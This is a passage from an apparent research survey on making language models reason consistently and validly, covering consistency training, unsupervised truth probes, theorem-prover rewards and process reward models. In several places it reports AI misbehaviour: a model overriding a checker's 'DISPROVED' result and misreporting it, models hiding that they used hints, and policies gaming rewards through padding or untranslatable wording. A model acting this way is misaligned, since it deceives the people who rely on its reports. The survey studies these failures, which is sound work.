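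These tests used short answers about everyday objects, and people supplied the rules. A reasoning path seldom comes with a list of the rules that connect its statements. Training on a wrong rule also teaches the model errors, and Calanzone and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately use invalid rules to steer a model toward chosen conclusions.

### Scoring several answers together

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general scheme that includes logical rules as one case. Standard training scores each answer separately, so it cannot detect inconsistencies between answers. For example, a model may score well both times if it agrees with one user who writes "MSG is harmful for you, right?" and another who writes "MSG is safe and just adds flavor, right?"

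Their remedy is a function φ (phi) that takes a set of related questions and the model's answers to them. In its simplest form, φ is 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they are not. The developers define one relation between questions and another between answers, and the answers are inconsistent only when the first relation holds and the second fails. For the MSG questions, the first relation is that the questions ask the same thing but reveal different opinions, and the second is that the answers mean the same thing.

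The function can enter training in several ways. If L is the ordinary training objective, where higher is better, the developers can maximise L on the condition that φ averages exactly 0. They can instead add φ as a weighted term:

maximise L + λ × (average of φ)

A third option is to find the consistent distribution of answers closest to the model's current one and move the model toward it. In practice, this usually means sampling sets of answers, discarding the inconsistent ones and training on the rest.

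The weighted term has the same form as a consistency penalty with P = −φ, and reinforcement learning can use φ directly as a reward. But φ scores a set of answers as a whole, so if two answers conflict, it does not show which one is wrong, and training can restore agreement by changing either.

A program can compute φ when the relation is simple. Otherwise, Pres and colleagues suggest using a reward model trained on human judgments, a second language model, or even the model in training. The forum post *Automating Consistency* sketches a recursive version of the last option. The model makes a claim and lists statements that support it. In a fresh context, the developers ask the same model whether each supporting statement is true and, separately, whether it would support the claim. They penalize any "no", then repeat the procedure on the supporting statements. The post presents this as a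 quick thought and reports no experiment. The number of questions would grow quickly with depth. With three supports per statement and four levels, one claim requires 120 supporting statements and 240 questions. The procedure would also miss a falsehood that the model accepts in every context.

Pres and colleagues themselves raise a more basic objection. A model can satisfy φ by giving answers so cautious that they never contradict each other. If it tells both users that the effects of MSG "depend on many factors", it gets a perfect score without helping either user.

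They reply that developers should not train on φ alone, and can instead combine it with objectives that reward helpful and specific answers, or apply it late in training with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They also argue that φ is practical to specify because judging whether two answers agree is easier than producing a good answer.

The reply is reasonable for evasive answers if the other objective can detect evasion. It addresses confident errors less well. A model that gives both users the same false account of MSG is specific and consistent, and a rater who does not know the facts may find it helpful. A penalty for moving away from the original model would also preserve that model's errors. Pres and colleagues report no experiments of their own, and they leave open when consistency training makes models more robust and when it makes them too rigid.

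### Searching for truth without labels

Some researchers have hoped that consistency could also identify the truth where nobody has reference answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start from the idea that truth has a structure few other properties share. For example, a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for something with that structure in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text.

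The method turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It runs both through the language model, whose weights do not change, and records the activations. It then subtracts the average activations of all "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the final word is not the most obvious difference between the two groups. A probe, a small function with its own adjustable weights, converts each set of activations into a number between 0 and 1.

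Let p⁺ be the probe's output for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its output for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the sum, over all questions, of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet this condition, so the second term adds a penalty unless one of the outputs is close to zero. The formula does not use correct answers.

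*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can minimize this loss without detecting truth. If h is 1 for questions that have some yes-or-no property and 0 for the others, a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has zero loss, the lowest possible, whatever the property is.

Suppose the property is having an odd number of words.

| Question | Words | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss | Probe's answer | Correct answer |
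|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Is Paris in Italy? | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| Is seven even? | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
| Is gold a metal? | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no | yes |

For "Is seven even?", the first term is [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 and the second is min(1, 0)² = 0. The probe is right half the time, which is no better than chance, yet a probe that answered all four questions correctly would have the same loss. There are 16 ways to answer four yes-or-no questions, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to answer a thousand, and each has a probe with zero loss.

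The proof shows that such probes exist but doesn't show that training will find them. A probe used in practice is a simple function of the activations and might be unable to count words. The feature it finds depends on which ones stand out in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by asking whether film reviews were positive and adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. A substantial share of the probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

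In a more realistic test, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a model trained to follow instructions, this did not happen when the prompt gave her opinion once, but it did when the prompt repeated it several times. The researchers note that the probes may have tracked whether the word stating her opinion matched the final word of the text, which is a simpler feature than the opinion itself.

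They also compared contrast-consistent search with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most and uses no consistency condition. The two methods gave similar answers, which suggests that the consistency condition contributed little to the success of contrast-consistent search.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that more rules would solve the problem, even though few properties could satisfy them all. Representing what various people and groups believe helps a model predict human writing, and a coherent but mistaken set of beliefs satisfies the same logical rules as a correct one. This part of their case is a conjecture about future methods. Attempts to fix the problem have so far focused on the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar activations and normalises each group separately, which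 removes some distracting features, but the most prominent remaining feature need not be truth either.

### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximisation, or ICM, adds a much stronger condition. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a pretrained model, one that has learned only to predict text, to label a whole set of claims as true or false. They look for labels that each follow naturally from the others in the model's judgment. For a labelled set D, the score is

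U(D) = α × Σᵢ log P(label i | claim i and all the other labelled claims) − I(D)

The sum measures mutual predictability, which rises with the probability the model assigns to each claim's label given the other claims and their labels. I(D) counts logical conflicts, such as two different answers to the same question that are both labelled true. The weight α starts at 50.

A model might be asked to label the claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", along with the reverse of each. Logic requires one claim in each pair to be true and the other false, which leaves four possible labellings. The condition in contrast-consistent search could not choose among them. Mutual predictability favours the labelling that calls honesty and correct code more harmless, because it fits a concept the model learned from human text.

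Checking every possible labelling is infeasible, so the algorithm searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, or returns to an earlier one, and gives it the label that the model finds likeliest given the rest.
3. It looks for logical conflicts and changes labels to resolve them.
4. It keeps the result if U rises. If U falls, it sometimes keeps the result anyway, but less and less often, which helps it to escape from poor early choices.

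The search needed about two to four steps per claim. On one benchmark, it recovered most of its accuracy even when all the initial labels were wrong. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the labels it had produced.

| Task | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on supplied labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (reference) | 67.0% |
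| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (reference) | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowdworkers) | 53.0% |

The mathematics result is the closest to a consistency penalty, because a solution counted as correct only if both its steps and its answer were right. ICM beat human labels on the third task, but each human label came from a single crowdworker, while each test label was the majority vote of four. On another task, guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, people scored 60% and ICM scored about 80%, the same as training on correct labels.

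Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on those labels, and then trained the assistant against the reward model. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with production-quality human labels, but it scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The researchers suspect that human labels are better for these more exact tasks. The labels were fixed before reinforcement learning began, so the experiment does not show what would happen if the assistant could raise its reward by changing its own measure of coherence.

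Two failures show what the method depends on. The researchers built a test in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem favored mentioning the sun. When the researchers removed the logical checks, the search almost always gave every claim the same label on the task of comparing replies. Such labels are very easy to predict from one another but contain no information. A single rule, that A and B cannot each be better than the other, was enough to prevent this.

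In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), Qiu, Ismail and colleagues propose an explanation for why the method works. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under the pretrained model, which is closely related to ICM's first term. In their example, mustard is a more likely burger sauce than mayonnaise (0.35 against 0.30), and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But people who use mayonnaise on one use it on both, so the pair "mayonnaise, mayonnaise" has probability 0.30, while "mustard, ketchup" has 0.175. Maximising coherence therefore selects the answers that are most likely together, even when each is less likely on its own.

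On this account, the supervision comes from pretraining, and coherence helps to the extent that the pretrained model already reflects how correct answers go together. Qiu and colleagues prove a bound on accuracy that tightens as coherence rises, but it also depends on N, the number of examples with known labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, accuracy over all questions differs from accuracy on the labelled ones by at most

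√[(−2 × coherence + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

With a thousand labels, δ = 0.05 and answers whose joint probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the difference could still be 0.32. With no labels, the bound guarantees nothing, and their explanation of that case relies on a conjecture. In their experiments, optimizing too strongly for coherence made the search settle on a narrow set of answers, so they optimized less strongly and stopped early.

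In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests were too favourable. In those tests, truth was usually the most prominent feature, true and false examples were about equally common, and the model could answer every question. They built datasets without these advantages. Instead of ICM, they used a method that needs less computation and repeatedly relabels examples using the model's previous labels. They cite evidence that this method labels about as accurately as ICM, but their results are only indirect evidence about ICM itself.

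One dataset contained public statements that varied in accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Another dataset contained sequences of computer commands, with training sets in which 99% or all of the examples were safe, as they might be in a real search for malicious code. A third mixed mathematics with political value judgments, to test whether the methods would be confident only about the mathematics. No method performed reliably on any of the three. Canavan and colleagues also tried combining several label-free predictors and adding correct labels from easier tasks, but these measures only partly restored performance.

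## Checking each reasoning step with a theorem prover

A theorem prover is a program that looks for a formal proof by applying fixed rules of inference. When two of a model's answers conflict, a constraint between them cannot show which one is wrong. A prover checks whether a single step follows from the premises it uses, so a failure shows which step has the problem. But provers accept only formal logic, and models mostly reason in ordinary language. Methods that use a prover as a reward differ mainly in how they turn ordinary-language reasoning into formal logic.

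### One argument, from text to reward

Suppose a question supplies three premises: Tom's father is a surgeon, every surgeon has a medical degree, and anyone with a medical degree has studied anatomy. The model writes: "Tom's dad is a surgeon, so he has a medical degree. So he has studied anatomy." The pipeline splits this path into two steps and lists the premises and conclusion of each. A language model then translates them into first-order logic. The first step becomes:

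- Father(a, Tom)
- Surgeon(a)
- for every x, if Surgeon(x) then Degree(x)
- therefore, for some x, Dad(x, Tom) and Degree(x)

The prover finds no proof because it treats "Father" and "Dad" as unrelated symbols. The translator has to add a premise that no human writer would state, that for every x and y, if Father(x, y) then Dad(x, y). The step then passes. The second step needs no added premise because it keeps the word "dad" and applies the rule about anatomy.

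The pipeline then turns each pass or failure into a number. A failure is weaker evidence than a pass, because no program can decide the validity of every first-order step, and a prover has to stop searching at some point even if a proof exists.

Xu, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LogicReward*, a method they first released in December 2025, use the prover Isabelle in this way. They call the adding of unstated premises "soft unification", and the trouble with "father" and "dad" is their example. Each step gets a premise score and a logic score. The premise score compares every sentence the step relies on with the premises in the question, takes the closest match by cosine similarity (a measure of how alike two sentences are, with 1 for identical ones), and averages the results. The logic score is

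- 1 if the translation is grammatical and Isabelle proves the step,
- 0 if the translation is grammatical and Isabelle does not prove it,
- the average probability the model gave to the tokens of the inference, if the translation is not grammatical.

The score for the whole path is

½ × (average over steps of [premise score + logic score] / 2) + ½ × (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong)

Suppose both steps about Tom's father have a premise score of 0.9, the second step passes, and the answer is right. The total then depends on what happens to the first step.

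| First step | Logic score | Score for the path |
|---|---|---|
| Isabelle proves it | 1 | 0.975 |
| Translation is ungrammatical; average token probability 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Isabelle does not prove it | 0 | 0.85 |

Wrong answers score at most 0.5 and right answers at least 0.5, so good steps never raise a wrong answer's score above a right one's. But a step that can't be translated lowers the score far less than one that is refuted. A policy trained directly on this score could therefore gain by wording its doubtful steps in ways the translator can't handle.

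Many steps could not be translated. Without soft unification, only 13.5% of translations were grammatical. Soft unification raised this to 39.5%, so about 60% of steps still received a score based on the model's own confidence. Xu and colleagues therefore added a repair stage. For two responses per question, a language model used Isabelle's error messages to rewrite the added premises until the step passed or the model reached a limit on attempts. After this repair, 72.6% of translations were grammatical.

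### What the score added to reference answers

The researchers took about 6,000 questions from eight datasets on logic and textual inference, and collected eight responses to each from Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to imitate the highest-scoring response to each question and to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. They used the score only to choose among finished responses, and didn't train either model in a loop to raise it. The results therefore provide little evidence of how reliable the score would be in reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues say that using it there would slow training.

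Llama's average accuracy on the eight tasks rose from 60.4% to 71.4%, and Qwen's from 82.3% to 85.5%. To test how much of the gain depended on the prover, the researchers trained Llama on the same questions but used other scores for selection. They also repeated the comparison without reference answers.

| Score used to choose Llama's training examples | With reference answers | Without |
|---|---|---|
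| LogicReward | 71.4% | 64.3% |
| Process reward model | 66.0% | 62.3% |
| Average token probability | 64.3% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 60.2% | 59.6% |

Without reference answers, LogicReward's gain over the original Llama shrinks from 11 points to 3.9, and its lead over plain token probability is one point. Its lead over the process reward model in the first column may also be smaller than the 5.4 points shown. A plain average of the eight task scores gives 68.9% for LogicReward and 67.3% for the process reward model, a gap of about 1.5 points.

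The written reasoning did improve. Reviewers read 100 responses with correct answers from each of three models and looked for misused premises, invalid inferences and skipped steps. The LogicReward model's reasoning was sound in 68% of its responses and flawed in the rest, while Qwen3-8B's was sound in 57% and DeepSeek-R1-8B's in 43%.

### Having the model write the formal steps

A second approach removes the separate translator. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) first asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to follow its reasoning with a complete proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Few of the proofs compiled, and those that did were often a single command telling Lean to simplify the problem automatically, which revealed nothing about the reasoning.

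They then asked for something easier. After its ordinary reasoning, the model writes a list of formal steps. Each entry has a label, the premises or earlier entries it depends on (fewer than five), one new conclusion in logical notation, and the name of the rule applied. The model does not have to prove anything. A prover takes each entry separately and tries to derive its conclusion from what it depends on. The reward is

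- 1.0 if the answer is right and every step passes,
- 0.3 if the answer is right but some step fails,
- 0.1 if the answer is wrong but the format is correct,
- 0 otherwise.

This amounts to a consistency penalty of 0.7 on right answers, applied once no matter how many steps fail. Wrong answers get no credit for good steps, so a group of responses that are all wrong and in the same format provides no training signal about logic.

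Chen and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on 769 problems from ProverQA, a set of synthetic logic puzzles, for about 14 hours on eight GPUs. For comparison, they trained the same model on answers and format alone. They used a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, to judge whether each reasoning path was valid as well as correct.

| Test set | Reward | Right answer | Right answer and valid path |
|---|---|---|---|
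| ProverQA, hard | Answer only | 91.3% | 22.0% |
| ProverQA, hard | Formal steps | 93.0% | 76.1% |
| New, harder puzzles | Answer only | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| New, harder puzzles | Formal steps | 91.9% | 56.1% |

This is the clearest evidence that a step check can remain useful during reinforcement learning and improve the validity of the reasoning when an answer check does not. On the first test set, the share of valid paths more than tripled, while accuracy hardly changed. The judge of validity was a language model, and the researchers checked it by hand on only 20 outputs. In that sample it was slightly too strict with the method's own paths, an error that would not create the gap.

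However, the setting was favourable. Every premise and answer option came with a formal version, so the model never had to translate sentences into logic. The researchers also removed puzzles whose answer was "uncertain". Under these conditions, reference answers are nearly redundant for the top reward, because if the premises are consistent, each step follows from them, and the last step is an answer option, that option must be right. The reference answer matters for the 0.3 reward, which gives the policy a training signal before it can produce a fully checked path. The experiment does not show whether training would work without the reference answer.

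### Checks that run while the model writes

A prover that scores a finished reasoning path cannot stop an early mistake from affecting later steps. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, let the model call a checker while it reasons. The model writes a step in words, then a short program that uses either an algebra package or Z3, a solver for logical and arithmetic constraints. The program runs, its output goes into the text, and the model continues from there.

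The researchers prepared Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters by having them imitate 14,117 worked examples. DeepSeek-R1 had written the reasoning in these, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had added the programs. Then came 120 steps of GRPO. Leaving out small deductions for length, stray tags and too many calls, the reward for a well-formed response is

R = 1 + 3 = 4 if the answer is right
R = 1 − 3 = −2 if the answer is wrong

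Malformed responses receive a larger negative reward. The second term is called the "logical correctness reward", but it depends only on whether the answer matches the reference. No term depends on what the checks found, so they affect training only through their effect on the final answer.

The programs seemed to help. On six benchmarks in logic, mathematics and science, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.9%, against 37.0% for a model trained on the same problems without the programs. Most of the gain came from imitation, which had already brought the model to 49.8%; reinforcement learning added 2.1 points. The abstract's gains of 10.4% and 14.2% over rival methods are relative, and correspond to 4.9 and 7.3 percentage points. The benefit is not all due to logical checking, since the programs also do calculations that the model might get wrong on its own.

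A model can disregard a check's verdict when the verdict carries no reward of its own. An early version of the model was asked for the smallest perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers, which is 27 (8 + 9 + 10). It proposed 81, which is not a cube, and wrote a program to confirm it. The program printed "DISPROVED", but the model wrote that the check had seemed to contain an error and on closer inspection confirmed 81. Cao and colleagues blame a training format that required a formal check after every step, and they relaxed it so that the model could simply calculate.

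The researchers also report that the share of "satisfiable" intermediate steps rose from 14.7% to 17.0% during reinforcement learning, and they take this as a sign of sounder reasoning. But "satisfiable" means only that a set of constraints is consistent. Testing a valid step with its conclusion negated gives "unsatisfiable", as in one of their own worked examples.

### How often a checker may be wrong

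A correct prover never accepts an invalid formal step. A translator and a prover together can accept an invalid English one, so the combination behaves like any other imperfect checker. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, give a mathematical theory of such checkers, which they call verifiers. Their verifier receives a problem and a partial path, and says yes or no to the latest step on the assumption that the earlier ones are correct. Accepting a bad step is a soundness mistake. Rejecting a good one is a completeness mistake. (Soundness here belongs to the checker, and is a different thing from sound reasoning.)

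In the theory, a learner starts with a finite list of candidate verifiers, one of them perfect, and finds out after each judgment whether it was correct. If the learner follows the majority of the remaining candidates, every mistake eliminates at least half of them, so 1,024 candidates allow at most 10 mistakes. A learner that must never accept a bad step can accept a step only when every remaining candidate does, and a wrong rejection may eliminate just one candidate. The researchers prove that for some lists of 1,024, this learner can be forced into 1,023 mistakes.

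Tolerating even one soundness mistake changes the picture. With n candidates and a budget of k soundness mistakes, the total number of mistakes need not exceed the largest m for which

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k + 1) ≤ n

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. For 1,024 candidates the limit is 1,023 when k = 0, 44 when k = 1 and 18 when k = 2. Balcan and colleagues also define a quantity, the soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension, that gives the exact optimum for any class of verifiers.

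Their other main result shows how much a good checker can help a weak model. Suppose a model writes a correct next step half the time. It completes a ten-step path correctly about once in a thousand attempts. If a perfect checker lets it retry each step up to ten times, it succeeds about 99% of the time. If the checker wrongly rejects 5% of good steps, success falls only to about 98%, because the model can try again. If the checker instead accepts 5% of bad steps, about 39% of the finished paths contain an error. The general theorem is similar. How often the system outputs a wrong path depends on how often the checker accepts bad steps (soundness mistakes), while rejecting good steps (completeness mistakes) mostly makes the system answer "I don't know".

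A checker also has to learn from situations its own verdicts create. A wrong rejection can lead the model to make unusual attempts that would never arise under a perfect checker. The researchers construct a case in which a checker trained only on an expert's sessions must either reject good steps at a constant rate or accept bad ones at a rate of at least order d/m, where d measures the complexity of the class of verifiers and m is the number of sessions. Training the checker on its own sessions reduces the rate of accepting bad steps to about 1/m.

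These theorems assume that someone can supply correct labels, that a perfect verifier is among the candidates, and that the model being checked stays fixed. The model may react to a rejection, but its weights are not updated to win more acceptances. The theorems therefore support using a checker as a filter. A soundness mistake could do even more harm in reinforcement learning, because each bad step that the checker accepts becomes more likely.

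### When the formula and the text differ

The cube problem above had a second error besides the arithmetic. The program tested whether 3 × 27³ was the cube of a multiple of 3, which has nothing to do with consecutive integers, so a "PROVED" result would have been as uninformative as the "DISPROVED" one was.

Running the translation catches some of these errors. When Cao and colleagues built their training examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the output of every program it wrote. In a sample of 9,162 reasoning paths, all the predictions exactly matched the actual output in 60%, and the researchers discarded 15% because the mismatches were too serious. But a program can produce the predicted output and still be a wrong translation of the original sentence.

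A helpful translator is a particular problem because it may write down the step the argument needed instead of the one it contained. A similar problem arises when the policy writes its own formulas. Chen and colleagues point out that full reward does not guarantee sound reasoning, because the formal list may not cover everything in the text. A policy could jump to a conclusion in its prose and then give the prover a valid derivation. The fixed premises and answer options in their setup limit what the list can contain, but nothing checks the prose.

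Fully formal proofs, such as those that AI systems produced in Lean in 2026, have no informal steps to translate, so passing the check establishes that every step is valid. Someone still has to confirm that the theorem as written in Lean is the intended one.

### Valid steps from false premises

The earlier argument that Einstein died in 1965 would pass any prover. The premise score in *LogicReward* would catch the false premise about his age only if the question gave his true age. It might still miss it, because the score uses cosine similarity, which measures how alike two sentences are, and "Tom's father is a surgeon" is very similar to "Tom's father is not a surgeon".

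Soft unification makes the problem worse because it lets a language model add premises. Any step becomes valid if the model adds the premise "if these premises hold, so does this conclusion". The repair stage makes such premises more likely, since it keeps rewriting the added premises until the prover accepts the step. In Xu and colleagues' example, a man gives a speech at a costume party, and the step concludes that he is public speaking. The first added premise, that someone who gives a speech is speaking, was not enough to prove this. The repaired premise was that if a man gives a speech, he is public speaking, which is the step itself in general form. That premise is reasonable, but a false one would have passed in the same way.

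An added premise can also contradict the others. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the prover would accept every later step that uses those premises. Testing the premises for consistency first would catch this case, but not a false premise that is consistent with the others.

### Whether the answer depended on the steps

A reasoning path may pass every check even if the model would have given the same answer without it. The answer is still true if the reasoning is sound, but rewarding valid steps in training may teach a model to write good justifications for answers it reaches some other way. That skill is of little use on questions where the other way fails. Researchers test for this by intervening in the reasoning process and observing whether the answer changes.

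In one kind of test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that a professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, as reported in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

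Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The models acknowledged the hints at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure, probably in part because the new hints were more explicit. One method of classifying the responses gave an overall rate of 69.7%, and another gave 82.6%. These rates are better for comparing models within one experiment than for measuring honesty. *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a 2026 study of the same kind, found that when models followed a misleading hint, they mentioned it only in their thinking text in 55.4% of cases, and in neither the thinking text nor the visible answer in 11.8%.

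Other tests alter the reasoning path itself. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took paths that had led to right answers, changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the error reached the final answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The mathematics problems had changed numbers and the others had changed claims, but a large gap remained when the researchers swapped the two. Changed claims in the easy mathematics reached the final answer 6.5% of the time, and changed numbers in harder arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time.

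On easy problems, then, the model mostly reached its answer regardless of what the altered step contained, so a penalty on that step would have applied to text that had little effect on the answer. Ignoring the step is not necessarily bad behaviour, since a model also counts as ignoring it when it notices a wrong number and continues with the right one without mentioning the correction.

Editing text can also exaggerate how much an answer depends on the reasoning, because the model can see the edit and may follow it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared editing the text with changing the model's activations. Their puzzles were chains of two to six lookups among invented words. Where the model stated an intermediate result, they replaced its activations with those from a run with a different result, then checked whether the answer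 changed to the one implied by that result. In Qwen3-4B, it did 76.9% of the time, while editing the text changed the answer 88.2% of the time. Replacing activations at a random position changed it 11.3% of the time.

Their results on difficulty differ from the pattern in Gemma. Qwen3-4B's dependence on its steps stayed between 75% and 79% at every length, while the smaller Qwen3-1.7B's fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six. The tasks are very different, and a model cannot recall the answer to a lookup puzzle with invented words. Neither result supports a general rule about when written steps matter.

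*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that when a reasoning path's stated answer conflicted with its correct working, models tended to follow the stated answer. Damaging the end of a path can therefore have a large effect just because the answer is written there.

Writing reasoning steps in a formal structure does not ensure that a model uses them. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 models fill in a structure that fully determines the answer, such as a marking checklist that adds up to a grade or a record of a program's variables as it runs. They then edited the structure and asked for the answer again. Qwen3-235B's output matched its own record of a program's run in 74% of cases, but matched the record both before and after the edit in only 16%. The researchers suggest that strong models can work out the result directly from the program, so they don't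 need the record.

Stronger instructions helped only a little. The gap largely disappeared when the model passed its structure to an external tool that calculated the answer. Using the tool guarantees that the answer depends on the written structure, at least for tasks where a program can compute the answer from that structure. A list of formal steps that ends in the answer meets that condition, if the system takes its answer from the last checked step instead of asking the model for it again.

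## Learned models that score reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a reasoning path written in ordinary language, so it does not need the formal translation that a theorem prover requires. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It learns to score steps from labelled examples instead of applying fixed rules of inference, so a policy can learn to exploit its mistakes.

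### Where the step labels come from

Human readers are the most direct source of step labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), people labelled each step of a mathematical solution as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution, and anything else is negative. At first, the labellers extended each solution from a step they had approved, and many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps.

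Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (2023) estimates them by cutting a solution off after a given step and having a model complete it several times. If two of four completions reach the known answer, the step's "soft" label is 0.5, and its "hard" label is 1 because at least one completion succeeded. With four completions from a 70-billion-parameter model, the hard labels were 86% accurate on school mathematics.

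A completion-based label measures whether a model can still reach the right answer after a given step, so it can mark an invalid step as correct if the model later recovers. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) therefore compared these labels with a language model's judgment of where each solution first went wrong. The two agreed on only about 40% of 860,000 samples. A scorer trained on that 40% was much better at locating errors than one trained on all the completion-based labels.

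As Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, the scorer typically outputs a number r between 0 and 1 for each step, based on the question and the path so far. Training minimises

loss = −y log r − (1 − y) log(1 − r)

where y is the label. A score of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the step is good and 2.30 if it is bad. Some newer scorers write a critique of the step before they score it.

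### Combining the step scores

To compare whole responses, developers have to turn the step scores into one number. Suppose a question asks for the price of a $40 shirt after a 25% discount and a $5 coupon. A model writes four steps, with these scores:

1. 25% of 40 is 10. (0.9)
2. So the sale price is 40 − 10 = 20. (0.2)
3. The coupon brings it down to 20 − 5 = 15. (0.9)
4. The answer is $15. (0.95)

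Steps 3 and 4 follow correctly from the wrong figure, so a model that scores each step separately rates them highly. Another response reaches the right answer, $25, in three steps that each score 0.8.

| Response | Last step | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps, wrong answer | 0.95 | 2.95 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Three steps, right answer | 0.80 | 2.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Wrong answer plus two filler steps at 0.95 | 0.95 | 4.85 | 0.81 | 0.20 |

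The last step's score and the sum of the step scores both rank the wrong response above the right one. The mean ranks them correctly unless the wrong response contains filler. Only the minimum ranks them correctly with or without filler.

The best way to combine step scores depends on what they mean. Some scorers estimate the chance of reaching the right answer given everything written so far. A good scorer of this type would give step 4 a low score, so the last step's score would be enough. If a scorer looks for the first error, the minimum makes more sense. But one mistakenly low score can make the minimum wrong, and *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that the mean worked better than the minimum or the sum. That paper used the scores to select responses for training, so the policy was not rewarded directly for raising them.

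Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, give a formula for the effect of filler. If a path has k steps with mean score r̄, adding m steps with mean score ū changes the overall mean by

m / (k + m) × (ū − r̄)

In the example, this is 2/6 × (0.95 − 0.74), or about 0.07. Added steps can never raise a minimum.

They tested this by taking correct solutions to school mathematics problems, changing each final answer to a wrong one, and searching for edits that still raised the score. To find a variety of weaknesses, the search kept the strongest edit in each of 25 categories (five types of edit at five sizes). Against Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a widely used open scorer, it found 44 successful edits when they averaged the step scores and one when they took the minimum. Most of the increase came from padding, and empty remarks raised the mean as effectively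 as false claims of verification did. The minimum helped less on a harder set of problems, where the search found 41 successful edits against the mean and 19 against the minimum. Even there, the largest increase was only 0.020 with the minimum, compared with 0.232 with the mean.

Testing many categories can still miss the worst weakness. In a simulation with 576 categories, Shihab and Afrin repaired 96% of them, but the worst remaining weakness was still 62% as severe as the original worst one. When they fine-tuned the real scorer on the edits that had fooled it, the number of test problems with a successful edit fell from 8 of 54 to between 2 and 4, but the strongest remaining edit still raised the score by more than half as much as the strongest edit had before.

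### How far a policy can optimise a learned score

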